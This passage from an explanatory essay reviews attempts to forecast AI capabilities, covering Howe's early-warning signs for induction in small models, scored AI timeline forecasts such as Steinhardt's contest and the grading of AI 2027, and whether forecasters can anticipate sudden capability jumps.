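Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warnings inside models during training. He studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Smith" followed "Mary" earlier in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Smith" after the next "Mary". To learn induction, a model first develops a component that retrieves information about the previous word.

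Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting numbers. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The earlier component gave a median of 975 steps' warning, about 15 percent of the training run, and predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain the ability. The models' overall error predicted the order equally well, but with only 50 steps' warning. Howe then tested his forecasting rule, without changing it, on new models with a different width and then on a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 cases.

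Howe then designed a language in which the earlier component was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten, so every alarm was false. He fixed this by requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the model's ability to copy repeated text. In forecasts about combinations, the presence of one necessary part may likewise be weak evidence that the whole system is about to work, because another part may be missing.

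Howe says he has not shown that his method works for leading models. He knew which component came before induction, but nobody knows which components come before most of the abilities that worry people. He also had many small models to compare, including some that could never learn the ability, while a leading laboratory may do its largest training run only once. Outsiders could not use the method without access to the model during training, so an ability that a laboratory had watched develop for weeks might look like a sudden jump to everyone else when the model was released.

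### The forecasting record

No method has a record of predicting AGI, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Survey results from AI researchers have also been unstable. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, the date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

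Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests by the end of June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that AI did much better than they expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and somewhat better on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Progress was slower than expected on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate interference.

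The surprise on MATH came from combining existing developments. Google's language model PaLM scored 8.8 percent. More training on scientific and mathematical text raised the score to 33.6 percent, and sampling many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one raised it to 50.3 percent. Both methods were public knowledge, or close to it, when the forecasters predicted a score of only about 13 percent.

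Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd himself correctly argued that initial training, reinforcement learning, extra computing time for each answer and software for agents would all continue to deliver gains, but he greatly underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath. Knowing which developments will be combined is evidently not enough to predict the resulting capabilities.

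Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included numerical predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on these measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
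|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH score by June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU score by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Todd: FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress in 2025 | 100% | 65%, later put at 75% |

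The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also changed repeatedly. According to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's next update made only a slight change.

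In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) made a much larger revision. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The revision is therefore a forecast of faster feedback, which could be continuous, rather than of a particular missing piece.

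### Underestimating speed and missing a jump

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The record largely supports this, although *AI 2027* is an exception. But forecasters can underestimate AI either because progress is steadily faster than they expected or because they missed a sudden jump, and a single score at the end of a forecast doesn't show which happened.

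Suppose a forecaster expects a measure to rise by 10 points a year. In one world, it rises by 20 points a year. In another, it rises by 10 points a year but also jumps by 20 points after nine months. After two years, the forecast is 20 points too low in both worlds, but the error grows steadily in the first and appears all at once in the second.

| Time since the forecast | Error if progress is twice as fast | Error if there is one jump |
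|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 points | 0 points |
| 12 months | 10 points | 20 points |
| 18 months | 15 points | 20 points |
| 24 months | 20 points | 20 points |
| 36 months | 30 points | 20 points |

AI progress since 2024 looks more like the first world. On Epoch's index, scores rose above the old trend mostly because progress sped up, and only slightly because of the step when reasoning models arrived. Todd's error on FrontierMath could also have happened without a jump. If all the problems in a test are equally hard and ability rises steadily, the score takes as long to rise from 1.4 to 32 percent as from 32 to 94 percent. So if someone predicted a rise from 1.4 to 32 percent, but ability rose twice as fast as they expected, the score would reach 94 percent in the same period.

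None of these forecasts tested whether anyone can foresee a jump, because none of them was about one. A better test would be to ask forecasters every year how likely it is that a single release in the next year will beat the record on Epoch's index by at least 15 points, which is about a year of progress at the faster pace. They could answer without knowing how AGI will work.

However, finding out who was good at answering it would take a long time. Suppose one forecaster gives such a jump a 5 percent chance each year and another gives it 10 percent. After ten years without a jump, the evidence would favor the first by only about 1.7 to 1. If AGI arrives as soon as the AI Futures Project now expects, people will have to decide how to prepare for a jump long before they have a record that shows who forecasts well.
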